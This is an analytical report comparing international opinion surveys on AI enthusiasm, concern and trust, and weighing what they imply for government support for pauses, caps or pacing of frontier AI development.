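# Public optimism and fear about AI across countries, and what they imply for support for pauses and caps

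## What the surveys measure and why the answers could matter for limits on AI

Since 2022 pollsters have repeatedly asked people in dozens of countries how they feel about artificial intelligence (AI). Enthusiasm tends to run higher in Asia and Latin America than in Europe and North America, and press reports often generalize this to say that people in poorer countries are more enthusiastic than people in richer ones. For instance, *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* (Cyprus Mail, 2025) reports that people in emerging economies trust AI more readily and feel more optimistic and excited about its benefits than people in advanced economies.

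Melbourne researchers and the professional services firm KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) puts trust in AI systems at 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age and education.

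Such findings now bear on whether governments would back international limits on the most advanced AI, which most of these pollsters did not ask about. Most governments lead countries that do not build it. If their citizens like AI, a leader who agreed to a limit might lose votes at the next election. But people can enjoy using a chatbot and still want someone to stop companies from building far more capable AI.

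### Enthusiasm and concern

People in emerging economies are usually said to be more enthusiastic about AI and less concerned about it. These are separate claims, because many people feel both enthusiasm and concern. Gillespie and colleagues found that 68% of their respondents were optimistic about AI and 61% were worried, so at least 29% were both. The market research company Ipsos reports the same overlap in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), where excitement and nervousness are almost equally common worldwide.

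The evidence that people in emerging economies are more enthusiastic about AI is stronger than the evidence that they are less concerned. Gillespie and colleagues report that worry is the dominant emotion in many advanced economies and optimism in emerging ones, but this only compares the two feelings within each country. If 80% of people in one country feel optimistic and 60% feel worried, while in another 50% feel optimistic and 60% feel worried, optimism dominates in the first and worry in the second, even though the same share of people are worried in both. When the researchers asked about particular harms, such as job loss, privacy and misinformation, 79% of respondents expressed concern, and answers were similar across countries.

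Some countries are also exceptions to this pattern. Brazil is a middle-income country, but *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, places it beside the United States among the most concerned of 25 countries. In India, nervousness about AI rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025 while excitement rose by 2, according to *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index.

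Concern may well matter more than excitement for support for limits on AI. Someone who is excited about AI but also afraid of it has a reason to support a limit that someone who is only excited lacks.

### Four things people judge

"Attitudes to AI" is a loose phrase, because pollsters ask people to judge at least four different things.

Ipsos asks about products and services that use AI, so respondents will probably think of tools they have chosen to use and can stop using, such as a translation app or a chatbot.

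Pew asks about the increased use of AI in daily life, which includes AI that other people use on the respondent, such as software that sorts job applications for an employer. Someone who likes AI products may like these uses much less.

Other questions are about AI's effect on humanity, or on a whole society over decades. Stanford HAI reports that only 21% of the American public expect AI to have a positive effect on the economy over the next 20 years, and that 64% expect it to lead to fewer jobs. The most extreme questions are about human survival. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20% chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years, and The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) begins its argument with that figure.

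Finally, some pollsters ask whether companies are developing AI too fast, or whether they should build much more powerful systems at all. In an Associated Press-NORC poll from early October, quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow.

Only this last kind of question bears directly on a limit. A halt to the development of more powerful models need not take away anything that people already use. A shopkeeper in Nairobi who uses a chatbot to write to her suppliers could keep it, so her fondness for it is little evidence of whether she would mind the limit. It would be stronger evidence if she believed that the limit would deny her a better or cheaper chatbot next year. Some people surely do believe this, but asking her whether products that use AI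 make her excited cannot show whether she does. Even the answer "too fast" does not establish support for a limit, because a person can think that companies are rushing and still distrust any government that proposes to slow them down.

### Who answers

Pollsters reach people in two main ways, and the choice can affect the results. An *online panel* is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys on the internet, so it excludes anyone without internet access. Ipsos relies mainly on these panels. In a *probability sample*, nearly every adult has a known chance of being selected. For example, interviewers might draw addresses at random across a country and visit each one, whether or not the household is online.

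The difference matters because in many countries people who are seldom online feel differently about AI from everyone else. Poushter and colleagues found the widest divide in Greece, where 52% of those who go online less often are mainly concerned about AI, compared with 20% of those who are online almost constantly. If a similar divide exists in India or Kenya, an online panel will miss many of the most concerned people there, but far fewer in Sweden, where almost everyone is online. Sampling would then explain part of the gap between poor and rich countries.

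### Income, region and the frontier

"Emerging economy" has no single definition. The simplest one covers every country that the World Bank classifies as low-income or middle-income. The Bank classifies countries by gross national income per person, in dollars. For its 2026 fiscal year, it used 2024 incomes and classified countries at or below $1,135 as low-income and those above $13,935 as high-income. It split the countries in between into two middle-income groups at roughly $4,500.

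Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* explains that these thresholds are absolute, so a country moves up when its own income crosses one, regardless of other countries' incomes. The Bank revises the groups every July. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) describes the latest revision, in which six countries moved up.

Some well-known studies divide countries differently. Gillespie and colleagues name six emerging economies where enthusiasm is especially strong: China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. But the World Bank classifies Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as high-income, according to the list reproduced in *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026) by ACPE, an American body that accredits pharmacy schools. Moving these two countries to the high-income group would narrow the gap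 between the groups, even with the same survey answers.

The common contrast between emerging economies and "the West" also leaves out Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which are rich but not Western and are among the most informative countries. Singapore resembles its poorer neighbours. Stanford HAI lists it with Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia as places where more than 80% of people expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Japan has some of the lowest rates of agreement with statements about AI anywhere. Among South Koreans who have heard a lot about AI, 39% are mainly excited, while the median for all adults across Pew's 25 countries is 16%. If national income drove attitudes, all three countries should resemble Germany or Canada, and if something about Asia did, Japan should resemble Singapore. Neither explanation fits all three, so "emerging against Western"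 is best treated as a rough label for a pattern whose causes are still unsettled.

For limits on AI, whether a country builds frontier AI matters more than its income. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the newest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. According to The Korea Times, the United States has roughly 75% of global AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%, which leaves about 5% for all other countries. A country is *behind the frontier* if its companies and institutes do not build such models, however rich it is, so the term covers both Norway and Kenya.

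| | Builds frontier AI | Behind the frontier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-income | United States | Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Norway |
| Emerging economy | China | India, Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya |

Some of the best-known evidence of enthusiasm for AI in emerging economies comes from China. But a limit on AI would mean China's government holding back its own companies, whereas for India or Brazil it would mostly hold back companies from other countries.

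### Pause, cap and pacing

A *pause* is a temporary halt to developing AI beyond a stated level of capability or computing power. The best-known proposal for one, the March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called for laboratories to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A *cap* is an upper limit with no end date, such as a treaty forbidding anyone to train a model with more than a fixed amount of computing power.

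Some proposals fall between a pause and a cap. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has gathered over 50,000 signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The newsletter *AISN 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence* reports that the prohibition would last until certain conditions are met. It is closer to a cap because it has no end date.

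The views of governments behind the frontier began to matter in practice in 2026, when people who build frontier AI started asking for international cooperation on its speed. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They argued that every company and every country faces strong pressure not to slow down alone. In September, one of the signatories, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Both documents are addressed mainly to the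 leading countries, but a limit that only those countries observed would leave gaps, because companies could move their work abroad and new developers could appear elsewhere. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to an earlier proposal by Amodei, adds that a catastrophic loss of control would harm both members and non-members of any coalition, so rules need to cover both.

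*Pacing* is milder than a pause or a cap. Amodei wrote in September that companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had, but training and technical progress would not halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes another version, in which governments would define thresholds of dangerous automation in AI research. A company that crossed one would face incentives to shift resources from its riskiest research to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

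The July letter is milder still. Its signatories want the means to slow down, but the blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this does not commit them to slowing down now. A government could therefore endorse the letter, support pacing and reject a cap without contradicting itself. Its voters could hold all three views too, but a poll offering only "regulate AI" or "do not regulate AI" would not reveal that.

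### From an attitude to a government's decision

Even if Indonesians are enthusiastic about AI, their government would not necessarily lose support at home by backing a cap. They might still accept limits on AI, or not care enough about the issue for it to change their support for the government. The government might also back a cap despite losing support.

Indonesians may be less enthusiastic than the surveys suggest if the people who answered differ from those who did not, or if people in different countries use the same words differently. Their enthusiasm may also have little to do with whether they support limits on AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% of people think AI needs regulation, with majorities in almost all of the 47 countries, so many people clearly both like AI and want rules for it. But "regulation" can mean labeling a fake video, and support for that does not establish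 support for a cap.

*Salience* is the weight an issue carries when people judge a government. A voter may tell a pollster that she opposes a cap but decide her vote on the price of rice and the state of the schools. Opposition from 60% of the public could therefore do a government less political harm than opposition from a small group that cares intensely, such as the owners of technology firms.

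A government that knows exactly what its voters want may still do something else. It may value its relations with Washington or Beijing more than a few points of popularity, or hope to get access to chips in exchange for signing an agreement. Ministers can also shape opinion, for instance by telling voters that a cap would restrain foreign companies without affecting the AI people already use.

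## Online panel surveys from 2022 to 2026

Most of the evidence that people in emerging economies are enthusiastic about AI comes from online panels. The best-known series is the AI Monitor, which Ipsos has run every year since 2022. For the fifth wave, Ipsos (2026) interviewed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026.

Ipsos treats its samples in most rich countries as representative of adults under 75. For many emerging economies, it warns in its methodology note that respondents are more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population, and that the results reflect the views of the population's more "connected" members. In India, the sample covers only part of the urban population, so the Indian figures below reflect the views of something like the connected urban middle classes and are weak evidence about rural Indians.

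### Excitement and nervousness in 2026

Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that products and services using AI make them excited, and separately whether they agreed that such products and services make them nervous. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each. The figures for Britain and the averages come from Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026).

| Country | Income group | Excited | Nervous |
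| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Emerging | 83 | 40 |
| India | Emerging | 79 | 63 |
| Indonesia | Emerging | 76 | 43 |
| Brazil | Emerging | 52 | 41 |
| Japan | High-income | 47 | 31 |
| Germany | High-income | 37 | 41 |
| United States | High-income | 33 | 64 |
| Britain | High-income | 29 | 62 |
| Average of 32 countries | | 51 | 50 |

In India, the two figures add up to 142%, so at least 42% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The same calculation gives at least 23% for China. In Japan, the figures add up to only 78%, so at least 22% of respondents agreed with neither statement, and the low nervousness there does not indicate enthusiasm. Across the 32 countries, people under 35 were the most likely to feel excited (56%) and also the most likely to feel nervous (52%).

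Across all 32 countries, excitement differed far more by income group than nervousness did. In the median emerging economy, about 66% of respondents were excited, compared with about 40% in the median high-income country. The medians for nervousness were about 48% in emerging economies and 50% in high-income countries.

This need not conflict with Ipsos's summary, which reports that people in Europe and North America are more likely on average to feel nervous. English-speaking countries account for much of that regional difference. Ipsos describes the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand as the more anxious group, which Britain has now joined. Germany, at 41%, is level with Brazil and within a point of China. Japan also counts as a rich country when countries are grouped by income, but as part of Asia when they are grouped by region.

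People in a given emerging economy probably like AI products much more than Germans or Americans do, but are about as likely to be nervous about them as people in rich countries generally. These answers don't support the claim that people there would reject limits because they see nothing to fear. The answers also aren't evidence that people there would support limits, because Ipsos asked only about products and services.

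### Expectations about the economy and jobs

Expectations about AI's effect on the economy vary even more across countries than excitement about AI does. In China, 77% of respondents thought that more use of AI would improve the national economy over the next three to five years, compared with 65% in India, 18% in Britain and 14% in Canada. The gap between China and Canada is 63 points, while the largest gap in excitement in the table above is 54.

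In *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, its report on the previous wave, Ipsos (2025) observed that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, were mostly those where people expected it to benefit the economy. If Indonesians like AI mainly because they expect growth from it, they might mind a cap that they thought would slow growth, even if they could keep every tool they use now. But the survey cannot establish that hope for the economy causes the excitement, because someone who is simply fond of AI may answer both questions favorably.

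Most respondents in India expected AI to help the economy, but 58% expected it to replace their current job within five years. That share was 64% in Thailand and 14% in the Netherlands, compared with an average of 35% across the 32 countries.

Ipsos found that 56% of Britons expected AI to make the job market worse over the next three to five years and 14% expected it to make it better, but only 22% expected AI to replace them personally.

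One explanation for the Indian answers is that respondents did not take "replace" to mean "leave unemployed". A separate Ipsos survey for Google in autumn 2025 gives this some support. In India, 31% of those who answered a question about the next five years thought they would have to find an entirely new industry or role because of AI, about twice the 21-country average of 16%. But 54% thought AI would make their work easier, also well above the average of 39%. Someone who expects to move from data entry to a better-paid job that uses AI can predict that AI will replace her current job and still look forward to the change.

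If that is right, people can expect AI to replace their jobs without wanting protection from it. But many people in Thailand and India have something to lose if the change goes badly, so their enthusiasm might be less secure than that of Dutch people who like AI and expect to keep their current jobs.

### Changes since 2022

National differences in feelings about AI are older than ChatGPT. Kelley, Yang, Heldreth and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries, including Brazil, India and Nigeria, for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021). The title lists the four themes they found in people's responses, and how common each theme was differed between countries. Hardly any of these respondents can have talked to a modern chatbot, so at least some of the causes of these differences predate such chatbots.

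The Ipsos AI Monitor has recorded one large shift. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, when ChatGPT appeared, the share of people who said that AI products made them nervous rose from about four in ten to about half. It has stayed near that level since, although the tools have changed enormously.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives average nervousness about AI as 52% in the 2025 wave, up 2 points from a year earlier, in a sample of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Ipsos's own figures for that wave are 53% for nervousness and 52% for excitement. In 2026, nervousness was 50% and excitement 51%. People's views of how much AI affects them also changed little. From 2025 to 2026, the share who said AI had already changed their lives in the past three to five years rose from 53% to 54%, and the share who expected it to do so in the next three to five years fell from 67% to 66%.

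The fall in nervousness from 53% to 50% could partly reflect a change in the list of countries, because Ipsos covered 30 in 2025 and 32 in 2026. But adding two countries would not explain the whole fall. Even if only 30% of people in both were nervous, the average would drop by only about 1.5 points. Unless Ipsos also replaced some countries, a small part of the fall is probably real.

A steady average can also hide large changes within countries. Excitement in Britain fell by 8 points in one year, to 29%. The share of Britons who thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025. Advising a government based on one year's figures for one country is therefore a considerable risk. An international agreement on AI would take years to negotiate, and by then public opinion may be quite different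 from what Ipsos found in spring 2026.

### Google's survey of 21 countries

Google, which has an obvious interest in the results, commissions the second large series. For the third wave, Ipsos (2026) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries between 22 September and 10 October 2025. Outside the United States, Ipsos used online panels and "river" sampling, which recruits people while they are visiting websites. In the United States, it used a panel it had recruited by probability methods.

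The samples outside the United States may therefore be tilted towards people who like technology. In Ipsos's country tables, 88% of Nigerian respondents had used an AI tool in the previous twelve months, compared with 54% of Americans. The Nigerian figure is unlikely to hold for all Nigerian adults, many of whom are offline. But the better American sample probably doesn't explain why Americans look so gloomy, because Canadians, whom Ipsos surveyed through ordinary online panels, gave almost identical answers on excitement and concern.

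Google's main question asked respondents whether they were excited about the possibilities of AI, concerned about its risks, or mostly one but somewhat the other, with no option for evenly balanced feelings. Google's *From experimental to essential* (2026) reports that 53% leaned towards excitement and 46% towards concern, whereas Pew Research Center, in its 25 countries, found more people concerned than excited.

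The table combines the two answers that lean towards excitement. It also gives the percentage who thought AI in the workplace would create jobs and ultimately help workers, rather than eliminate jobs and hurt them, and the percentage who thought AI was very or extremely likely to lead to humanity's destruction by 2050.

| Country | More excited than concerned | AI will create jobs | AI likely to destroy humanity |
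| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nigeria | 80 | 73 | 23 |
| United Arab Emirates | 71 | 63 | 34 |
| India | 69 | 63 | 46 |
| Mexico | 69 | 64 | 24 |
| South Africa | 65 | 45 | 38 |
| South Korea | 65 | 63 | 14 |
| Brazil | 61 | 59 | 28 |
| Argentina | 58 | 50 | 18 |
| Singapore | 56 | 57 | 20 |
| Germany | 47 | 39 | 12 |
| Britain | 45 | 38 | 22 |
| Japan | 44 | 69 | 13 |
| United States | 33 | 29 | 18 |

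Six of the 21 countries are emerging economies: India, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Argentina. The median share of people leaning towards excitement is 67% in these six and 47% in the 15 high-income countries. In both the AI Monitor and Google's survey, people in emerging economies are more enthusiastic. But an answer to Google's question can count towards excitement or concern, not both, so the results can't show whether people in emerging economies are more excited or less concerned.

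Ipsos also asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 10, how promising they found eight uses of AI and how concerning they found eight risks. Emerging economies and high-income countries differed more over the uses than over the risks. The median rating in emerging economies was 0.6 to 1.1 points higher for every use, and 0.2 to 0.5 points lower for every risk. For instance, people in emerging economies rated AI as a learning aid at 7.7, compared with 6.6 in high-income countries, and the risk of job losses at 6.9, compared with 7.2.

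This supports the AI Monitor result, because the questions are different and a high rating on one does not force a lower rating on another. But people in emerging economies seem a little less worried about specific harms, so "no difference in fear" would be too strong.

Answers to one question in Google's survey point more clearly the other way. Ipsos let respondents pick up to three emotions to describe how they feel about what AI will be like in five years. In the median emerging economy, 15% chose "scared" and about the same share chose "distrusting", compared with 23% and 28% in the median high-income country. A respondent who picks "interested", "hopeful" and "excited" cannot also pick "scared", even if she is. This limit would lower the figures for fear wherever enthusiasm is high, and probably accounts for some of the difference, though perhaps not all of it.

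The median share of respondents who thought it very or extremely likely that AI would lead to the destruction of humanity by 2050 was 26% in emerging economies and 18% in high-income countries. India had the highest figure, at 46%, and Germany the lowest, at 12%. Indians were also unusually likely to expect good outcomes, with 52% rating it very or extremely likely that AI would create enough abundance for people to live off its benefits. Some Indian respondents may be more inclined to choose strong answers to any question. Even so, the results suggest that fears of catastrophe are not confined to rich countries.

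Enthusiasm and fear coexisted in South Africa, where 65% of respondents leaned towards excitement about AI, but 55% expected it to eliminate jobs and hurt workers, and 38% thought the destruction of humanity was very or extremely likely. In Japan, only 44% leaned towards excitement, although 69% expected AI to create jobs, the second-highest share of the 21 countries.

Google also reports that 58% of people put AI innovation ahead of protecting industries through regulation, while 41% preferred protection. This is weak evidence about limits on frontier AI, because respondents had to choose either advances in science and medicine or the protection of affected industries, and neither option mentioned safety. In India, 54% chose protection through regulation, the highest share in the survey, and 53% did in South Africa, but only 29% did in Nigeria. All three are among the more enthusiastic countries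 surveyed, so enthusiasm alone is a poor guide to how people answer even this question.

### Trust in AI and in those who oversee it

In the Melbourne and KPMG study of 47 countries, Gillespie and colleagues measured trust more than excitement. KPMG sponsored the study and has a stake in the subject, since it advises companies on adopting AI. The study found more trust in emerging economies than in advanced ones. Google's survey found the same pattern when it asked more narrowly whether people trust AI tools to give accurate information. In the median emerging economy, just under 80% of respondents trusted them a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 50% in the median high-income country. Here too, some rich countries resemble the emerging ones, with 79% in South Korea and 77% in Singapore.

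Trust in the companies that make AI tools matters more to support for limits than trust in the tools themselves. Google reports that 74% of people have confidence in technology companies to oversee AI in the public interest, but that includes the 39% who have only "some confidence". In the Ipsos tables, 35% have total confidence or a lot of it. That share is 73% in Nigeria, 64% in India and 13% in the United States.

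Governments do worse on the same question. Only 37% of Nigerian respondents have a lot of confidence or total confidence in their government to oversee AI, about half the share who have that much confidence in technology companies. In South Africa, the figures are 28% for the government and 58% for the companies. The companies are ahead in all six emerging economies and in most of the rich countries. The exceptions are Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, where more people have confidence in the government.

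A Nigerian government that backed a cap would thus be restraining companies that its online citizens trust more than they trust the government. That could make the cap harder to defend at home than one would expect from the figures on nervousness. But whether people trust companies or governments more seems to depend on what they think each would be doing. In the 2025 AI Monitor, Ipsos found that 54% of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while 48% trusted that companies using AI would keep their data safe. People may well trust a company to develop AI and still prefer that the government write the rules.

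## Surveys that try to represent whole populations

Surveys that contact people at random, at their doors or by phone, reach people whom online panels miss. In these surveys, attitudes toward AI differ much less between emerging economies and rich countries than they do in online panels. Many people in emerging economies also say they have heard little or nothing about AI, which online panels are poorly suited to detect.

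### Pew's survey of 25 countries

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the most useful survey of this kind. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and another 5,023 in the United States that June.

Interviewers met people face to face in all nine emerging economies (Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey) and in one rich country, Israel. They telephoned people in 13 other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and South Korea. The Australians and Americans belonged to standing panels whose members pollsters had picked at random, so people could not sign themselves up.

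The choice of method follows national income almost exactly, which is the drawback of mixing methods this way. If people answer differently with an interviewer in the room, the difference will look like an effect of income, and Israel, the only exception, is not enough to separate the two.

Random selection doesn't guarantee a representative sample, because people can refuse. When Pew surveyed its American panel in March 2025, 89% of the members it approached took part. But the response rate was only 3% after counting people who had declined to join the panel or had since dropped out. Pew weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as education, race and party. Weighting can't correct for people who avoid surveys and dislike AI for reasons unrelated to those traits.

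Pew's interviewers first gave a one-sentence description of AI as something that learns tasks humans typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures. They asked how much people had heard about it, and then how its increased use in daily life made them feel. People could say they were more concerned than excited ("mainly concerned" below), more excited than concerned ("mainly excited"), or equally concerned and excited. The percentages come from Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025).

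| Country | Income group | Mainly concerned | Mainly excited | Equally both | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | High-income | 50 | 10 | 38 | 1 |
| Italy | High-income | 50 | 12 | 37 | 2 |
| Brazil | Emerging | 48 | 10 | 37 | 5 |
| Indonesia | Emerging | 32 | 14 | 49 | 5 |
| Kenya | Emerging | 31 | 17 | 43 | 10 |
| Germany | High-income | 29 | 17 | 53 | 1 |
| India | Emerging | 19 | 16 | 39 | 26 |
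| South Korea | High-income | 16 | 22 | 61 | 1 |

"Equally both" was the most common answer in 15 of the 25 countries, and "mainly excited" was the most common in none. "Equally both" is hard to interpret because it covers people torn between strong hopes and strong fears as well as people who feel a little of each and rarely think about AI. The first group might care a lot about a cap on frontier AI, while the second probably wouldn't notice one.

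In the median emerging economy, 31% of people were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 36% in the median high-income country. The medians for "mainly excited" were almost the same, at 16% in emerging economies and 15.5% in high-income countries. In the AI Monitor, the equivalent gap in excitement was about 26 points.

The countries within each group differ far more than the two medians do. Concern ranges from 19% to 48% in the emerging economies and from 16% to 50% in the rich ones. Brazil is an emerging economy, but Brazilians gave almost the same answers as Americans. South Koreans were the least concerned of all 25 publics, and South Korea and Israel, both rich, were the only countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

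Geography is a somewhat better guide to concern. In the three Latin American countries, 35% to 48% of people were mainly concerned, compared with 19% to 32% in the six other emerging economies. Among the rich countries, the range was 39% to 50% in the four English-speaking ones and 16% to 28% in South Korea, Israel and Japan. With so few countries in each group, several other groupings would probably fit about as well, so this pattern describes the differences without explaining them.

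### People who have heard little about AI

In Pew's survey, rich and poor countries differ much more in their awareness of AI than in their feelings about it. Only 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 53% of Japanese and 47% of Americans. Across the 25 countries, Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between this share and gross domestic product per head, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. South Korea, at 21%, is the main exception among the rich countries.

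In Kenya, 49% of people had heard nothing at all about AI, as had 43% in Indonesia and 35% in India. The median share was 32% in the emerging economies and about 10% in the high-income countries.

Many people who had heard nothing about AI still told Pew how it made them feel. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing and only 10% didn't answer the question about feelings, so at least 39% gave a view on AI without having heard of it before the interview. The same subtraction gives at least 38% in Indonesia and 25% in Brazil. These respondents were reacting to a one-sentence description, and perhaps to what they thought about new technology or the interviewer.

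People did express these opinions, but they could easily change them. A government in Nairobi would learn little from them about how voters would receive a limit on frontier AI. Voters' responses after politicians, companies and newspapers have argued about the limit would be a better guide.

In India, the problem is instead missing answers. There, 26% of respondents gave none of the three answers on feelings, and 19% would not or could not say whether they had heard of AI. Nigeria and Turkey each had 20% without an answer on feelings, compared with 2% in the median high-income country.

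India's low figure for concern should therefore be read with care. If everyone who gave no answer was mainly concerned, the true figure would be 45% rather than 19%, which is surely too high, since many of them probably have no feelings about AI. But Poushter and colleagues note that in several countries, people who were older, less educated or less often online were less likely to answer, and these groups also tend to be more concerned. Some of the people who gave no answer are therefore probably concerned.

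The gap in concern between income groups is also small enough that its direction depends on how missing answers are treated. Counting only people who answered gives median concern of about 34% in the emerging economies and 37% in the high-income countries, and median excitement of about 19% and 16%. Both gaps are about 3 points and fit the usual view that people in emerging economies are more optimistic about AI. Making the extreme assumption that every missing answer is concern gives median concern of 44% and 39%, which would make the emerging economies the more worried group.

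Within many countries, the people who have heard a lot about AI are the most excited about it. Among South Koreans who had heard only a little, 19% were mainly excited, about half the share among those who had heard a lot. But countries where more people have heard a lot about AI are not necessarily more excited. The share who had heard a lot was nearly four times as high in Japan as in India, yet 16% were mainly excited in both. People who already like technology may read more about AI, in which case greater publicity in countries such as India and Kenya would not make everyone else much more excited.

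### The United Nations survey of 21 countries

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP)'s *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) covers several large countries missing from Pew's 2025 list, including China, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Egypt. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the polling agency GeoPoll surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries, which UNDP says together have 63% of the world's population. GeoPoll interviewed people by telephone in 19 countries and used online panels with randomly chosen members in Germany and the United States.

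UNDP describes the samples as nationally representative, but it is vague about how GeoPoll drew them. Interviewers dialed random numbers "in some cases", which UNDP does not list. They also worked to quotas for age, gender and education. A quota gives the sample the right number of women over 60, for example, but those who own a phone and agree to talk about AI with a stranger may not be typical. The survey probably reaches poorer people better than an online panel would, but less well than Pew's home visits.

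UNDP groups countries by its Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education. In UNDP's *A matter of choice* (2025), the groups differ most clearly in how much people expect to use AI, averaged across education, health and work.

| Level of human development | Used AI in the past month (%) | Likely to use it within a year (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low and medium | 14.4 | 66.1 |
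| High | 23.6 | 68.9 |
| Very high | 19.0 | 45.9 |

The low and medium group includes India, Nigeria and Pakistan. An increase from 14% to 66% within a year would be extraordinary, especially in countries where Pew found so many people who had never heard of AI. The answers are more plausible as a measure of what people want than as a forecast. People without a doctor or a good school nearby have an obvious reason to want a cheap substitute. They might resent a limit that seemed to keep it from them, even if tutoring apps and symptom checkers could run on much weaker models.

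People in the poorest group were also more likely than others to think that AI would automate parts of their jobs and that it would help them do their jobs. IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development* reports that, worldwide, half of respondents thought AI could automate their jobs, and six in ten expected it to have a positive effect on their employment. Only 13% thought it could lead to job losses. This is so far below what other pollsters have found that the wording of the question probably explains much of the difference.

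The survey's results on trust come from press reports, because Bloomberg saw them before UNDP published them. The Star's *Study*, which carries the Bloomberg story, reports that more than six in ten people in developing countries had faith that AI systems serve the best interests of society. "Developing" here means any country below the "very high" level of human development. The share was 83% in China. Japan, at 65%, again departs from the pattern for rich countries. Tech Brew's *UN report finds gaps in global AI use and attitudes* (2025) gives 37.5% for the United States and 42.5% for Germany.

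Those two countries are also the only ones where people answered on a screen. Respondents often give more agreeable answers to a live interviewer than on a web form, so part of the difference between China's 83% and America's 37.5% may come from the method. But the method can't explain all of it, because trust was also lower in Greece and Australia, where GeoPoll surveyed people by telephone.

The UNDP and Pew findings can both be right. UNDP's evidence for enthusiasm in poorer countries is strongest on what people hope to gain from AI, whereas Pew asked people to weigh their hopes against their concerns.

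### The World Risk Poll

An older and much larger survey found nearly the opposite of the usual account. For the 2021 World Risk Poll, sponsored by the safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, Gallup asked 125,000 people in 121 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. The foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reports that 39% of people worldwide said "mostly help" and 28% said "mostly harm".

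Optimism was highest in Eastern Asia, where 57% expected AI to mostly help and 13% expected it to mostly do harm. Distrust was highest in poor regions, including Southern Asia and most of Africa. In Tanzania, 62% expected AI to mostly do harm, as did 57% in both Kenya and Uganda. At most a quarter of people in each country expected it to mostly help.

One explanation is that Gallup asked before ChatGPT existed, when people in Tanzania had little chance to use an AI tool and may have pictured robots taking factory jobs. Opinion could have improved since then as people tried the tools. Gallup also asked about a whole country over two decades, which leaves more room for worry than a question about an app. Even so, the result for Kenya fits with Pew's from 2025 better than one might expect. Although Pew offered a middle answer that most of the undecided could choose, nearly twice as many Kenyans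 were mainly concerned as mainly excited.

Gallup also questioned people without internet access, which makes the poll useful for judging online panels. Of people with access, 44% expected AI to mostly help, compared with 28% of those without. Schooling doesn't account for the gap. Among people with at most a primary education, 34% overall expected AI to mostly help, compared with 43% of those who had internet access.

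If these worldwide percentages held in a country where 30% of adults are online, an online panel would find that 44% of people expect AI to mostly help, when the true figure for all adults is about 33%. That 11-point error is serious, but it is less than half the gap in excitement between income groups in the AI Monitor. Missing the offline population could explain a good part of that gap, though probably not all of it. The calculation is rough because the two pollsters asked different questions and the effect of internet access surely varies by country.

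### More recent readings

For most countries, the best samples are now well over a year old. The United States is an exception, because Pew has asked Americans the same question nearly every year since 2021. In June 2026, 52% were mainly concerned about the increased use of AI in daily life, 9% were mainly excited and 37% were equally concerned and excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). The survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the rise in concern from 50% in 2025 could easily be chance.

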